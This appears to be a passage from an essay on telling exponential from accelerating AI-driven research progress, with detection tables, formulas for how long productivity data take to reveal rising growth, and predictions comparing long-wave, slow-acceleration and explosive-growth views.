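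In this test, an observer sees every idea as it arrives and, after a fixed number of ideas, must decide whether progress is exponential or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. Ideas arrive at a constant average rate under exponential progress, while each idea makes the next arrive sooner under accelerating progress. The observer knows the initial rate and how much each idea would speed up the next one if progress were accelerating.

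| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time needed | Average time left before the formula gives infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

With 10% improvements, each idea raises the arrival rate of the next by only about 4%, while the waiting times vary so much by chance that one is often several times another. The observer therefore needs 30 ideas, by which time about two thirds of the expected time has gone. Small, frequent ideas give an earlier warning because they supply more data. When the effect per idea is small, the number needed is approximately:

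ideas needed ≈ 3.2/ℓ^(2/3)

Here ℓ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which each idea raises the arrival rate. An effect one eighth as strong takes four times as many ideas to detect.

The months in the table depend on an assumed initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and Li and colleagues do not offer them as a forecast. Real observers would do worse, because they can't count ideas so precisely and don't know the initial rate. Like Ord, Li and colleagues find that a fixed delay before new AI can contribute to research keeps growth from becoming infinite, though it could still be extraordinarily fast. With a delay of three months, the number of completed doublings would itself double about every six months.

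National statistics arrive more slowly and contain more noise. Suppose yearly productivity growth typically strays 1.5 points from its trend, and the trend rises by b points a year. The rise then has about an even chance of passing the usual test for statistical significance after:

years needed ≈ (108/b²)^(1/3)

| Case | Rise in growth per year (b) | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario | 0.01 points | about 103 |
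| Upswing of Korotayev and Tsirel's long wave | 0.04 points | about 41 |
| Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario in the 2030s | 0.35 points | about 10 |
| Growth that rises by a full point every year | 1 point | about 5 |

The upswing of a 52-year wave lasts about 26 years, so it would usually end before anyone could detect it in these figures. The fast scenario would be obvious much sooner than the table suggests, because its growth rate already exceeds 6% in 2030.

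### Predictions for the next ten years and after

The table below combines the dates and models from the earlier cases. No single author makes all of these predictions, and the row on shorter waves assumes that each wave lasts 10 to 15 years.

| View | Productivity growth | Length of the upswing | Later slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal long wave | Rises by about one point, then falls back | 20 to 30 years | Lasts about 20 to 30 years, until another revolution takes over |
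| Shorter waves | Rises and falls repeatedly, possibly by more than one point | 5 to 8 years | Equally short, with the first one beginning within about a decade |
| Slow acceleration | Rises by about 0.1 points a decade | At least 75 years | None before about 2100, and later only if some tasks always need people |
| Explosive growth | Rises to 20% a year or more | From a few years to a few decades | Comes when energy, land or another limit stops the acceleration, after output has grown many times over |

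Productivity growth of 2 to 3% a year until 2036 would fit all four views. A long wave could be in its upswing, or still in a downswing that lasts until the early 2040s. Slow acceleration would have added only a tenth of a percentage point. Several short waves could average out to the same rate, and an explosion could still be delayed until companies adopt AI or until robots become good enough.

Growth of 4 or 5% for several years would be too fast for a long wave of the size Korotayev and Tsirel found. But it would not show that waves had ended, because the boom could fade once AI had spread through office work. A deployment period in Perez's model might also reach such rates, because she sets no limit on how strong a golden age can be. The boom would count as a shorter wave only if it gave way to a slowdown and then to another technological revolution within about 15 years.

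Only the explosive-growth hypothesis predicts productivity growth that is above 10% and still rising. If that happened by 2036, the normal long-wave and slow-acceleration hypotheses would both be wrong about this period, even if growth levelled off later. If it didn't, forecasts of an explosion in the early 2030s would be wrong, but forecasts of one in the middle of the century could still be right.

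A normal long wave and slow acceleration are the hardest to tell apart. Their paths separate clearly only when the wave should turn down, which could be between about 2045 and the early 2070s. Productivity growth would then fall by about a percentage point over the following decades in a normal wave, but would keep rising slowly under slow acceleration. This difference would be easier to detect than slow acceleration alone, but economists would still need many years of data after the expected peak to be confident that the downswing had not happened.
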